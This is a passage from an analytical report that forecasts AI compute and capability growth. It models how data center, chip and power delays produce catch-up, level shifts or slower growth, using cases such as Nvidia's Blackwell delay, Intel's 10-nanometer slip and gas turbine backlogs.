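The model's most contestable assumption is that experimental compute alone limits algorithmic progress. This excludes a software-only singularity, in which AI systems improve AI software at an accelerating pace without additional hardware. Whitfill and colleagues also tested a version that includes human researchers. In that version, which assumes OpenAI's staff grows 1.6x a year, halving compute growth reduces horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. But AI systems that do research could increase research labour much faster than hiring does.

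Some evidence suggests that this has begun. METR studied Anthropic for 11 weeks and reported its findings in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR estimates that benchmark scores of Anthropic's models have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause this. It tentatively estimates that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the acceleration.

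The size of the effect is uncertain. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, points out that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 with other companies' models included. Outsiders also can't check much of the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that METR's 80% figure for AI's share of the acceleration is too high. If AI makes researchers more productive, a company has good reason to buy more compute for their experiments, and this compute is separate from the training compute that METR ruled out as a cause. Once he accounts for experimental compute, AI's share falls below 50%. This brings the evidence closer to the model of Whitfill and colleagues, in which experimental compute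 drives algorithmic progress, but the two still conflict because labour contributes slightly more than compute in the equation Tadepalli uses.

The assumption that horizons grow at a constant rate has also weakened. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds strong evidence that METR's time horizon and two other measures sped up relative to a single trend since 2023. The best fit has separate trends for reasoning models and other models. Reasoning models show a one-off jump and then progress two to three times as fast as the others.

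According to *METR Time Horizons*, another online post, the faster progress of 2024 and 2025 came without faster growth in compute costs. By the post's estimate, after two years of doubling every 3.5 months, time horizons would be about ten times longer than at the old pace, equal to about two extra years of progress. If growth then returned to its old rate, this would be a level shift upward, and every later milestone would arrive two years early. If the faster growth continued, models would reach more milestones before 2028, so a compute slowdown then would delay fewer of them.

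Other findings suggest the forecast could be too optimistic. Under a power law, every tenfold increase in the time horizon is equally hard. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AIs on 228 tasks and found that 30-minute tasks are hardly more difficult for AIs than 2-minute tasks. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Part of the past growth came from this easier range, so the same growth in compute may lengthen the horizon more slowly from now on.

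Errors in the horizon measurements matter mostly for near milestones. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, finds that systematic errors in the human task times could move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but that doubling times change by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis. With a seven-month doubling time, a factor of 2.3 shifts every milestone by about eight months. A 10% error in the doubling time would take 12 doublings, or seven years, to produce the same shift (author's arithmetic).

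### OpenAI's higher spending plans

OpenAI has raised its spending plans several times since Whitfill and colleagues made their forecast. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*, reports that in February 2026 the company gave investors a target of around $600 billion by 2030, and that a July presentation raised the figure to $856 billion. Part of that increase may reflect a change in definition, because the July figure also covers infrastructure. Mint's *OpenAI's Planned Cloud Spending Hits $750 Billion as Computing Efforts Ramp Up* reports a projection of about $750 billion through 2030.

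Most of these totals include compute for serving users, which is outside the model. A breakdown reported by The Decoder fits the model better because it separates out training, which accounts for nearly $440 billion of the $665 billion for training and running AI models.

The forecast for distant milestones depends mostly on how fast spending grows around 2030, so a higher total doesn't necessarily mean a milder slowdown. OpenAI's July total is 43% higher than its February one. If OpenAI raised each year's planned spending by that percentage, compute would run about three months ahead of the earlier plan on a 4x trend (author's arithmetic), but it would grow no faster at the end of the decade. If most of the extra money came in 2029 and 2030, growth would slow less, and the delays to the most distant milestones would shrink the most.

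## When compute catches up or stays a fixed time behind

After a late delivery, compute usually returns to trend if later deliveries keep their original dates, and stays a fixed time behind if they are also late.

### What has to hold for catch-up

The developer in the earlier example has 100 units of compute and plans to double its total every six months, but the 100 units due in month 6 are delayed. Even if they never arrive, the developer will have 300 of a planned 400 units in month 12 and 1,500 of a planned 1,600 in month 24, as long as later deliveries come on time. The shortfall stays at 100 units while the planned total keeps doubling, so it falls from 50% of the plan in month 6 to 6% in month 24.

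The rest of the gap closes only if the delayed hardware is eventually installed, so suppliers must keep producing it during the delay. If a chip maker cuts output because a customer has nowhere to put the chips, a delay in power also reduces the number of chips made.

The developer must then install the backlog on top of everything else that is due, which means installing faster than trend. To be back on plan by month 12, it has to install 300 units in six months instead of 200. With less spare capacity it takes longer, but even a little is enough in the end, because the installation rate grows with the trend and the backlog doesn't. Suppose that smooth growth halts for d years, and that the developer can afterwards install a share s more than the trend requires. Compute is back on trend T years after the halt began, where

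r^T = r^d + (r^d − 1) / s.

After a six-month halt on a trend of 4x growth per year, compute returns to the trend 12 months after the halt began if there is 50% spare capacity. With 25% spare capacity, this takes about 15 months from the start of the halt, and with 10% it takes about 21 (author's arithmetic).

| Month | Late batch never arrives, later ones on time | Late batch installed with 10% spare capacity | Every batch six months late |
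|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 12 | 75% | 80% | 50% |
| 18 | 88% | 95% | 50% |
| 24 | 94% | 100% | 50% |
| 36 | 98% | 100% | 50% |

*Compute as a share of the plan, on a 4x trend. Author's arithmetic, assuming whole batches at the end of each period and no retirements.*

### Chips that wait for power

A developer can catch up most easily when it already owns the chips and lacks only a place to run them. In a 2025 podcast interview, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said that a company that can't finish buildings close to power fast enough may have "a bunch of chips sitting in inventory that I can't plug in" (Techzine, *Satya Nadella*). That sentence is hypothetical, but in the longer quotation in Redmond Magazine's *Generation AI* (2025), he adds that this "is my problem today" and that the supply of chips isn't the issue. Microsoft lacked "warm shells", meaning data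 center buildings that already have power and water.

Nadella didn't say how many chips were waiting or for how long. His remark is good evidence that a large operator has had chips in storage, but a forecaster can't use it to estimate how much compute Microsoft was missing.

When power reaches a site that already has chips in storage, the operator can start installing them at once instead of ordering chips and waiting for delivery. The remaining wait may still be substantial, since Data Center Dynamics says a large cluster of Nvidia chips usually takes about three months to get running. To clear the backlog, power must also arrive faster than new chips do, at least for a while. Otherwise, the operator installs the stored chips but has to store each new delivery in their place.

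Storing chips also has a cost, because newer chips offer more performance for the same money. Epoch AI finds that performance per dollar has grown by 49% a year since 2023. At that rate, a company that stores chips for six months could have bought 22% more compute for the same money by waiting (author's arithmetic). Wccftech reports that Nadella doesn't want to buy too many chips of any one Nvidia generation. An operator that holds back for this reason gets better chips, but can't be certain of having them when the power arrives.

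### Newer chips in a late building

A developer that hasn't yet bought chips for a delayed building may be able to install a newer generation than planned. If power is the limit, the gain depends on compute per watt. Nvidia's H100 draws up to 700 watts. The B200, from the next generation, draws up to 1,200 watts and counts as 2.5 H100s in Epoch AI's chip data. A building with 100 megawatts for its chips could run about 143,000 H100s, or enough B200s to equal 211,000 H100s. If the developer planned for H100s and the building was delayed until B200s were available, the building would open with 47% more compute than planned (author's arithmetic, ignoring cooling and other overheads).

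Newer chips don't always help by this measure. The B300, a later version of the B200, has the same rating at 8-bit precision but draws up to 1,400 watts. Switching from B200s to B300s would leave a developer with 14% less compute in the same building (author's arithmetic), though the B300's larger memory may make up for this in practice.

If every building is late and every developer fills it with the best chips of the day, the delay affects only part of the trend. Let q be the yearly growth in performance per dollar. The rest of the growth, r/q a year, comes from spending more on chips. The late buildings hold back the spending but not the improvement in chips, so

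shortfall = 1 − (r/q)^(−d).

If compute grows 4x a year (r = 4) and compute per dollar grows 1.49x a year (q = 1.49), a six-month delay eventually leaves compute 39% below trend, compared with 50% if chips didn't improve. Newer chips recover 1.7 of the six months, and the other 4.3 months of lag remain as long as spending stays behind schedule (author's arithmetic, assuming each project keeps its original budget).

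Chips improve in jumps. Epoch AI finds that performance per dollar was nearly flat until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which includes the B200 and B300, came to account for most new spending. A building delayed from early 2024 to that summer gained almost nothing from newer chips, but one delayed into 2025 could gain a lot. To confirm such a gain at a real site, an outsider would need to know which chips the developer first planned to use and which it installed. Companies seldom publish their original chip plans, so outsiders usually have to infer the gain from chip specifications.

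### Why a level shift can last

In a level shift, one delay moves the date of every later step. Suppose a single construction team builds a series of campuses, each twice as large as the last, and starts each one when it finishes the one before. If the first campus takes six months longer than planned, the team starts and finishes every later campus six months late, even though each of those takes exactly as long to build as planned.

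The lag lasts because the team is always busy. If it had a few idle months between campuses, it could catch up. A delay also carries forward when a design team can't start on its next chip until it has repaired the current one, or when a company pays for each data center with revenue from the last.

However, a stoppage at a factory with no spare capacity doesn't necessarily cause a level shift. Suppose a factory loses three months of output and then runs at full capacity, while its owner opens the planned expansions on their original dates. The lost chips are never replaced, but their number is fixed. On a 2.5x trend, they amount to 4% of the planned stock two years after the stoppage began. If the expansions also open three months late, the stock is 20% below trend on that date and every later one (author's arithmetic). So for a forecaster, the dates of the next expansions matter more than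 whether the factory is running at full capacity.

### Nvidia's Blackwell delay in 2024

The delay of Nvidia's Blackwell chips offers a way to test these ideas on real sales. Blackwell was meant to replace Hopper, the generation that includes the H100 and H200, but it arrived later than Nvidia first planned.

In May 2024, Nvidia described Blackwell as "in full production". According to CIO Dive, the company expected to begin production shipments in its second fiscal quarter (roughly May to July 2024) and increase them in the third (roughly August to October 2024). It expected customers to have working data centers in the fourth (roughly November 2024 to January 2025).

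On August 3, *Nvidia's upcoming AI chips reportedly face delay of 3 months or more* (Wong, 2024) cited a report by The Information that a design flaw would delay the chips. The report relied on two unidentified people who helped make the chip and its servers. According to Data Center Dynamics, Nvidia told customers that deliveries would move to early 2025.

Nvidia confirmed part of this on August 28, when its finance chief, Colette Kress, wrote that the company had changed the chip's mask, the template for printing its circuits, to raise the share of usable chips. In comments quoted by Fierce Sensors, she said Nvidia had shipped samples in the second quarter and would begin to ramp up production in the fourth. Quartz reports that Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said the chip needed no functional changes.

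The length of the delay depends on the milestone. The ramp moved from the third quarter to the fourth, or about three months, which matches the low end of the range in press reports. Production shipments moved from the second quarter to the fourth, or about six months. Nvidia didn't concede a delay, and Fortune (2024) noted that a fourth-quarter start still met an earlier promise to ship in the second half of the year. The May schedule is the better baseline because it was more specific than that promise.

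Once the Blackwell ramp began, it was fast. Nvidia had forecast several billion dollars of Blackwell revenue for the quarter ending in January 2025 but brought in $11 billion, according to Epoch AI's *Methodology*.

### Additions before and after the delay

If the delay had noticeably reduced the world's supply of compute, additions to it might have dipped in the second half of 2024. The January 2026 edition of Epoch AI's quarterly estimates can show whether they did.

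| Quarter | Hopper (H100 and H200) | Blackwell | All other chips | Total | Growth over the previous quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 Q1 | 551 | 0 | 374 | 925 | |
| 2024 Q2 | 649 | 0 | 471 | 1,119 | 21% |
| 2024 Q3 | 791 | 0 | 570 | 1,361 | 22% |
| 2024 Q4 | 681 | 508 | 714 | 1,903 | 40% |
| 2025 Q1 | 329 | 1,316 | 1,072 | 2,718 | 43% |
| 2025 Q2 | 228 | 1,646 | 1,173 | 3,047 | 12% |
| 2025 Q3 | 127 | 2,244 | 1,521 | 3,892 | 28% |

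*Additions in thousands of H100-equivalents, by calendar quarter. Author's sums of Epoch AI's central estimates for Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei. "Other" includes Nvidia's less powerful H20, which it made for China. Rows may not add up exactly because of rounding.*

Compute additions rose in every quarter. In the third quarter of 2024, when Blackwell should have been ramping up, Nvidia sold 22% more Hopper compute than in the second. Hopper sales fell by 14% in the fourth quarter, but Blackwell's first shipments were about five times that drop. Additions from other chipmakers also kept growing, partly because Google began supplying itself with a new generation of TPU chips.

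However, these estimates could miss a short dip. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* explains that Nvidia's fiscal quarters don't match calendar quarters, so the analysts spread each fiscal quarter's sales evenly over its months. This would hide a few weeks of low sales. The estimates for Amazon and Huawei are identical in all four quarters of 2024, so they can't show a dip of any length. Most of the 90% intervals also extend a factor of about 1.5 above and below the central estimate.

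The delay may have been much more serious for individual customers. According to Data Center Dynamics, Microsoft expected to have 55,000 to 65,000 Blackwell chips ready for OpenAI by the first quarter of 2025. At 2.5 H100s each, that is about 140,000 to 165,000 H100-equivalents, or around 40% of the compute OpenAI had at the end of 2024 (author's arithmetic). Even so, OpenAI's capacity grew about 4.5x in 2025, after 3.7x in 2024. The faster growth is consistent with a catch-up, but OpenAI may have planned to grow faster in 2025 anyway.

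### How much compute an earlier Blackwell would have added

The delay may have reduced Nvidia's sales even though they rose. To measure any shortfall, we would need to know how much Nvidia would have sold with a working mask from the start, which nobody observed.

Whether additions appear above or below trend depends on the baseline. In the two quarters before Blackwell's first sales, additions grew at an annualized rate of 2.2x. Actual additions were 15% above a projection at that rate in the fourth quarter of 2024 and 36% above it in the next quarter. But additions had grown about 6x a year in 2023, when the H100 was new, and extending that rate from the first quarter of 2024 puts the fourth quarter 46% below the projection (author's arithmetic). Neither rate is a sensible estimate of what Nvidia would have sold without the delay, because the slower one may already include the delay's effect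 and the faster one comes from a surge that was bound to end.

We can get a more useful range by supposing that each quarter's Blackwell shipments had come one quarter earlier. By the end of 2024, Nvidia would have delivered an extra 1.32 million H100-equivalents, the amount it actually shipped in early 2025. If Hopper sales had stayed the same, the world stock would have been 8.2 million instead of 6.9 million, so the delay left the actual stock 16% short. More likely, some customers would have bought Blackwell chips instead of Hoppers. If they had spent no more in total, the extra Blackwell chips would have displaced about 770,000 Hoppers, at Epoch AI's prices of $37,000 per Blackwell and $25,000 per Hopper, and the shortfall would have been 7%. For a stock that triples every year, shortfalls of 7% to 16% equal a lag of roughly one to two months (author's arithmetic).

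A shortfall this size is smaller than the uncertainty in the sales estimates. It also amounts to a shorter delay than the slip in the chip's schedule, because other chips made up much of supply and customers could buy Hoppers in the meantime.

It is also unclear from the sales figures whether the lag lasted. If Blackwell production was still three months behind its original path in mid-2025, the world stock was also up to 15% short on that date (author's arithmetic, assuming unchanged Hopper sales). If Nvidia had by then caught up to the output it would have had without the delay, the stock lacked only the chips that weren't made in the meantime, which were a shrinking share of the total. Nvidia's internal production plans from early 2024 would settle the question, but they aren't public.

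The same difficulty has returned with Rubin, the generation after Blackwell. In October 2026, Epoch AI found some signs that growth in additions had slowed further since 2024, but the signs weren't statistically significant. It suggested they might reflect a lull between generations, because Nvidia had only just begun to ship Rubin chips and had recorded no Rubin sales by the end of its July quarter.

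### Pauses in use

A company can also stop using compute it already has, as OpenAI did with the two-week pause in part of its training that it announced in August 2026. A pause like this doesn't remove chips or change delivery dates, so the stock of compute stays on trend. If every delivery had instead slipped by two weeks, compute on a 4x trend would have been 5% lower on every later date.

If a developer on a 4x trend paused training and left all its chips idle for two weeks, it would lose about 1.8% of the chip-time it had planned for the year that began with the pause (author's arithmetic). The loss is smaller if only some of the training stops, or if the chips do other work in the meantime. Models in training may come out up to two weeks late, but later models have as much compute as planned.

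A long pause could still affect supply. If developers expected to leave chips idle for a year, they would order fewer, and chip makers would have less reason to expand.

### How often other technologies returned to trend

This question about supply is central to the debate on "hardware overhang". Some people worry that if governments banned progress in AI for several years, chips would keep improving, so developers could train much larger models as soon as the ban ended and AI capability would jump back to its old trend.

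AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* looks for precedents in 21 case studies of technological progress and a database of 135 entries, most of which record both cost and production over time. The study searches several hundred graphs for a clear trend, then a pause, then rapid growth back to the trend. It counts a case as overhang only if something outside the technology caused the pause and better inputs drove the recovery.

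The land speed record is the only case that comes close to catching up with its old trend after a delay. It stopped rising in 1939, when the Second World War diverted industry to other work, and made little progress until 1963. Meanwhile, engineers had developed jet engines for aircraft. Once drivers put them into cars, the record rose rapidly for two years, but it didn't quite reach the old trend and then stalled again. Participants in a LessWrong discussion of *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* considered the US Navy between the world wars as another possible case. One commenter objected that a navy's size depends mostly on the international situation, not on technology, and that the other great powers' navies showed no such pattern.

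AI Impacts concludes that progress after a ban would be more likely to resume at a similar or slower rate than to catch up. It suggests that governments tend to extend temporary bans, that investors and talented people leave a banned field, and that a field's suppliers slow down when a major customer disappears. This last point matters for AI because its developers buy a large share of all GPUs and are the only market for TPUs.

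The study is weak evidence about late data centers, though. It doesn't report how many of the several hundred series had an outside interruption, so its one near-match can't be turned into a recovery rate. The interruptions were also much longer than a six-month wait for a power connection, which doesn't drive away investors or make chip makers close production lines. In a related AI Impacts list, the pulling power of locomotives stopped improving for 10 years from 1955, and the manned altitude record stood still for 16 years from 1935.

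Blackwell's delay also began with a flaw in the chip, and AI Impacts excludes pauses with technical causes. Its best example of a full return to trend, optical cable capacity, is in that excluded group. Capacity stopped growing because the fourth generation of cables needed three simultaneous design changes, while most generations had needed one. After engineers made all three, capacity rose quickly to its old trend and continued along it. This is only one case, but it resembles a late chip generation more closely than a wartime halt in car racing does.

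### Output after recessions

Economists have a larger sample of interrupted trends. In *Inflation and Activity* (2015), Blanchard, Cerutti and Summers examined 122 recessions in 23 advanced economies over about 50 years and compared later output with the trend before each recession. After about two thirds of the recessions, output stayed below the old trend even once the economy had recovered. In about half of those cases, output also grew more slowly than before. Roughly a third of the recessions ended in a catch-up, a third in a level shift and a third in a lower growth rate (this report's calculation from rounded shares).

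Part of this pattern may have causes other than the interruption. A boom before a recession makes the earlier trend look too steep, and a financial crisis or an oil shock can both cause a recession and reduce growth for years afterwards. Compute forecasts face both problems. For example, a trend fitted to 2023 would make almost any later path look like a lasting loss.

The shares themselves don't carry over to compute, because economies grow far more slowly. If output is a fixed amount below a trend that grows 2.5% a year, the percentage shortfall takes 28 years to halve. If the compute trend grows 4x a year, it takes six months (author's arithmetic). The percentage shortfall from a one-time loss of hardware can therefore mostly disappear within a couple of years if later projects stay on schedule.

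## When delays add up to slower growth

One late delivery doesn't lower the growth rate of compute, however late it is. Growth slows only if delays keep getting longer, or if yearly additions grow more slowly than before. This can happen if every hardware generation overruns its schedule, bigger projects take longer to build, a scarce component limits what companies can install each year, or late compute leaves a developer with less money for its next order.

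### Generations that each take longer than planned

Suppose each two-year generation of hardware gives a developer 16 times as much compute, or growth of 4x a year. Each generation starts when the previous one is finished, and each takes six months longer than planned. The developer still gets its sixteenfold gain, but only every 2.5 years, so growth falls to 16^(1/2.5), or 3.03x a year.

In general, if a developer plans p years for each generation and needs e years more, yearly growth falls from r to

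s = r^(p / (p + e)).

The effect depends on the length of the overrun relative to the planned cycle. An extra six months on a two-year cycle reduces growth from 4x to 3.03x, and so does an extra three months on a one-year cycle. In the earlier example of a developer that doubled its compute every six months, an extra six months per doubling cut growth to 2x.

| Extra time per two-year generation | Growth per year | Lag after three generations | Gain per generation needed to keep 4x a year |
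|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4x | None | 16x |
| 3 months | 3.43x | 9 months | 23x |
| 6 months | 3.03x | 18 months | 32x |
| 12 months | 2.52x | 36 months | 64x |

*Author's arithmetic, assuming that generations follow one another without overlap and that each still brings a sixteenfold gain, except in the last column.*

As the last column shows, growth can stay at the same rate when generations take longer if each one brings a larger gain. It can also do so if generations overlap, because a second team can start on the next one before the first has finished. If only one generation overruns, the developer's compute falls behind the trend by a fixed time and then grows at the old rate.

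### Intel's move to a two-and-a-half-year cadence

Intel went through a slowdown of this kind around 2015. It had been introducing a new manufacturing process, with smaller transistors, about every two years. In July 2015 it announced that its 10-nanometer process would come about six months late. Engadget's *Intel delays next-gen chips as Moore's law begins to crack* quotes Brian Krzanich, then Intel's chief executive, as saying that "our cadence today is closer to 2.5 years than two". He says in eWeek's *Intel Confirms Delay in 10nm Processors to 2017* that the 22- and 14-nanometer processes had each taken about 2.5 years.

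The six-month delay Intel announced was measured from a date it had already moved, so it understated how far the company had fallen behind its old two-year schedule. According to Tom's Hardware's *Intel's 10nm Cannonlake Chips Won't Arrive Until Second Half Of 2017*, Intel first promised to start making 14-nanometer chips in late 2013, but they only appeared in late 2014. The two-year schedule would have put 10-nanometer production in late 2015, and Fox Business' *Intel Corp. Officially Kills Tick-Tock* confirms that Intel had once expected this. AnandTech reports that by July 2015, volume production of 10-nanometer chips had moved from late 2016 to the second half of 2017. Intel was therefore up to a year behind its old schedule at 14 nanometers and 1.5 to 2 years behind at 10 (author's arithmetic).

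Intel's *Form 10-K* for 2015, its annual report to the US securities regulator, describes Moore's law as a doubling of transistor density about every two years. If each generation doubles density, stretching the cycle to 2.5 years cuts annual density growth from 41% to 32%, and growth over a decade from 32-fold to 16-fold (author's arithmetic). Krzanich was more specific about the new cadence than the filing, in which Intel promises a new process "approximately every two to three years".

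Intel filled the gap with Kaby Lake, a third family of 14-nanometer chips, to keep launching products every year. Anyone counting product launches would have missed the slowdown. Intel did not present the longer cadence as permanent. Krzanich said the company would reconsider it when moving from 10 to 7 nanometers, according to SiliconANGLE (2015).

Slower chip releases alone would only slightly slow the growth of AI compute, because most of that growth comes from higher spending. If chip generations took 25% longer, as Intel's did, growth in performance per dollar would fall from 1.49x to 1.38x a year, and growth in compute from 4x to 3.7x (author's arithmetic, assuming all the improvement comes with new generations and spending grows as before). Growth in compute would fall to 3.03x only if construction and spending slowed by as much as the chips.

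### Lead times that grow with scale

Even if every project finishes on schedule, growth can slow because the projects get longer. Edelman and Ho of Epoch AI use this reasoning to forecast that OpenAI's trillion-dollar cluster would come around 2035 instead of 2030. They argue that investors won't pay for a thousandfold increase in compute at once, because the returns are too uncertain. Investors are more likely to pay for a tenfold increase, see what it earns, and then decide on the next one. But each tenfold increase involves slower kinds of construction, so investors have to wait longer each time to see the returns.

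| Main constraint | Developer's investment in compute | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Renting chips | under $30 million | about 0 years |
| Buying chips | $30 million to $1 billion | about 0.5 years |
| Building a data center | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Building a very large data center or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Upgrading a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Building a new advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

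*Estimates by Edelman and Ho, September 2025.*

Some rows in the table are based on particular cases. For example, Meta waited six months for an expansion of 10,000 chips, and the machines needed to upgrade a chip factory take 12 to 18 months to arrive. Edelman and Ho estimate from the whole table that lead times grow by about one year for every tenfold increase in compute.

A straight line through the middle of each row gives the same answer, 1.0 years per tenfold increase, but much of the slope comes from the row for the new chip factory. Without that row, the slope falls to about nine months (author's arithmetic). This may matter because Edelman and Ho give inconsistent figures. Their main estimate is one year, but near the end they write that the increase could plausibly be four months "instead of 8 months".

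### From 2030 to 2035

The five-year delay is longer than one extra year per tenfold increase in compute seems to imply. OpenAI had about $15 billion worth of compute in September 2025, so reaching a trillion dollars requires a 67-fold increase, or 1.82 orders of magnitude (OOMs). At 2.2x growth a year, each OOM takes 2.9 years, and OpenAI reaches a trillion dollars around the end of 2030. If each OOM takes one year longer, growth falls to about 1.8x a year and the date moves back only about two years, to late 2032 (author's arithmetic).

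A longer delay follows if investors wait out the whole lead time at every step. A developer that multiplies its compute by M with each project, and waits L years for each, grows by

M^(1/L) a year.

Suppose that OpenAI orders $150 billion worth of compute, waits until it is in use, and only then orders $1 trillion worth. If a $300 billion project takes 4.5 years, as in the estimate for new chip factories, and each tenfold increase in project size adds a year, the two steps take 4.2 and 5.0 years. OpenAI then reaches a trillion dollars around the end of 2034. The straight line through the whole table gives shorter lead times and a date of mid-2033. Waiting a full lead time at each step therefore roughly reproduces the 2035 date only with the chip factory estimate.

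The steps could also be smaller. At 2.2x a year, OpenAI now takes a year for each 2.2x step. If that step takes one year longer for every OOM of growth since 2025, the time needed to grow by x OOMs is

t = (x + k × x² / 2) / g,

where g is 0.342, the current growth rate in OOMs a year, and k is the extra time per OOM, here one year. The result is 10.2 years, or late 2035. This version fits the published date best, and it also matches the explanation by Edelman and Ho that delays accumulate as compute grows.

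| Assumption | OpenAI reaches $1 trillion |
|---|---|
| Growth stays at 2.2x a year | end of 2030 |
| Each tenfold increase takes one year longer | late 2032 |
| Investors wait out two full lead times | mid-2033 to end of 2034 |
| Each 2.2x step takes longer as lead times grow | late 2035 |

*Author's arithmetic, starting from $15 billion in September 2025.*

In the last case, growth keeps slowing instead of settling at a new rate. It is 2.2x a year at first, about 1.5x after one tenfold increase and 1.3x by the time OpenAI reaches a trillion dollars. The delay is also proportional to k, the extra time per OOM. If the published five-year delay assumes one extra year per OOM, four months per OOM would mean a delay of about 20 months. If it assumes the eight months mentioned later, four months would mean a delay of two and a half years (author's arithmetic).

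All these rates measure growth in spending. Each dollar buys more compute every year, so 2.2x growth in spending means about 3.3x growth in capacity, and 1.8x means about 2.7x (author's arithmetic, assuming performance per dollar grows 1.49x a year).

### Whether lead times have lengthened so far

Edelman and Ho discuss several reasons their forecast of a slowdown could be wrong. xAI built Colossus 1 in 122 days, when a project of that size would typically take about two years. Companies can open a large campus building by building, and they can apply for permits before they have the money. Investors might also learn to predict returns without waiting for a finished project. Edelman and Ho doubt that these factors would prevent a slowdown. They note that a company may want to learn from its first buildings before starting later ones, and that their estimate omits some possible bottlenecks,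 such as training enough construction workers.

Recent projects suggest that large data centers can be built quickly. Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, updated in November 2026, reports that the largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years. OpenAI's Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, needs around two years and $32 billion, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*. That is at the short end of the 2–3 years the table gives for projects of about this cost. Across the sites that Epoch AI tracked in 2025, the time from the start of construction to one gigawatt of power ranged from 1 to 3.6 years.

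The fastest figure, a gigawatt in 12 months, was only xAI's projection for its Colossus 2 site. Epoch AI lists the site at 560,000 H100-equivalents in April 2026, 13 months after Epoch first recorded it. Even if these were all older H100s, the chips alone would draw less than 0.4 gigawatts, so xAI probably missed its projection (author's arithmetic).

Build times also leave out part of the lead time. Epoch AI counts from when satellite images or permits show that work has begun, after the company has found the land and the money. Data centers are also only one row in the table. Gigawatt sites built in two years show that data centers aren't taking longer to build, but they are no evidence about the new chip factories that account for much of the five-year delay.

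Opening a campus in phases shortens investors' wait for revenue. Epoch AI estimates Abilene's capacity at about 130,000 H100-equivalents in September 2025, 250,000 in December and 510,000 in May 2026, with a million expected in November 2026. OpenAI could therefore earn money from the first buildings more than a year before the campus was complete.

Spending hasn't slowed either. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, triple the 2025 amount, as Epoch AI reports. That is well above the forecast's 2.2x a year. Under the model, growth should already have begun to fall, though one year of faster growth doesn't refute a forecast for 2035.

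The schedule for future record-breaking sites shows some sign of slower growth. In mid-2026, Epoch AI expected the largest data center to grow from 1.1 million H100-equivalents in July 2026 to 3.7 million in January 2028. That is 2.2x a year, compared with 3.3x a year since August 2024 (author's arithmetic). However, companies may not have announced every site that will open by then, and a single fast project would raise the rate.

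A long lead time slows growth only if developers wait before placing the next order. A developer that trusts its forecasts can order early, but its orders must be very large. To grow 4x a year, it must order enough to reach 16 times its current compute if the lead time is two years, and 64 times if it is three (author's arithmetic).

### A ceiling on yearly additions

A company can install only as much compute in a year as its scarcest input allows:

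additions = the smallest of what its chips, buildings and power can support.

The limit on new compute might be gas turbines, grid connections, the fast memory that sits next to AI chips, or the packaging lines that join that memory to the chips. If the supply of one of these stops growing, additions of compute stop growing too, even if every project is on time.

Suppose that a developer's stock grew from 1 unit to 4 last year, so it added 3 units. If it can add only 3 units in every later year, its stock grows to 7, then 10, then 13. Growth in the nth year of the ceiling is

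1 + (r − 1) / (r + (n − 1) × (r − 1)).

| Years under the ceiling | Stock | Growth in that year | Share of trend compute | Time since the trend was at this level | Growth if only power is frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 1.75x | 44% | 7 months | 2.00x |
| 2 | 10 | 1.43x | 16% | 16 months | 1.67x |
| 3 | 13 | 1.30x | 5% | 26 months | 1.53x |

*Author's arithmetic, with no retirements. The last column assumes that new chips do 1.33x as much computation per watt each year.*

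Growth slows sharply because additions had to quadruple every year to stay on trend, but the developer still has more compute each year than the year before. Epoch AI similarly notes that flat spending on compute can keep the stock growing for years.

The last column matters when power is the scarce input. Judging by its power and computing capacity, OpenAI got about a third more compute per watt each year in 2024 and 2025. At that rate, if operators add the same amount of power every year, the compute they add still grows 1.33x a year, and growth in the total stock eventually settles at 1.33x a year instead of falling toward zero (author's arithmetic). Operators could do somewhat better by also replacing old chips in existing buildings.

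How long the ceiling lasts matters as much as its height. If it lasts one year and additions then return immediately to their original path, the stock is at 86% of trend a year later and 96% a year after that. If additions instead resume growing 4x a year from the frozen level, the stock settles at 25% of trend, a constant lag of one year (author's arithmetic). The growth rate falls permanently only if the ceiling stays in place or rises more slowly than the trend.

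### Gas turbines

Gas turbines come close to a ceiling of this kind, because manufacturers are expanding production much more slowly than AI compute is growing. GE Vernova, one of three global manufacturers, had increased production several times in 16 months and was still sold out through 2028, according to Bloomberg Government's *GE Vernova and Trump Team in Talks on Making More Gas Turbines* (2026). Turbomachinery Magazine (2026) reports that the company expected to reach output of 20 gigawatts a year in the third quarter of 2026, and was aiming for 24 in 2028 and 30 in 2030. These targets imply growth of 10% to 12% a year from 2026 to 2030 (author's arithmetic). GE Vernova had shipped only 3 gigawatts in the latest quarter, so even the first target required a large increase.

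Customers had meanwhile ordered 53 gigawatts and reserved production slots for another 63. If GE Vernova meets its targets and output rises steadily between them, delivering all 116 gigawatts will take until early 2031 (author's arithmetic). Orders and reservations totaled 50 gigawatts in May 2025, according to Axios' *AI isn't only driver of gas turbine demand, GE Vernova exec says* (2025). Siemens Energy has a backlog of about 60 gigawatts, and an executive told S&P Global that the company was booked out until fiscal 2028 and that slots for 2029 and 2030 were filling up very quickly.

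To an individual buyer, such a ceiling looks like a delay that keeps growing. If customers order 30 gigawatts of turbines a year from a factory that makes 20, the queue grows by 10 gigawatts a year, and each order waits six months longer than one placed a year earlier (author's arithmetic). The factory may still deliver every turbine on the agreed date, because it sets those dates further ahead as the queue grows.

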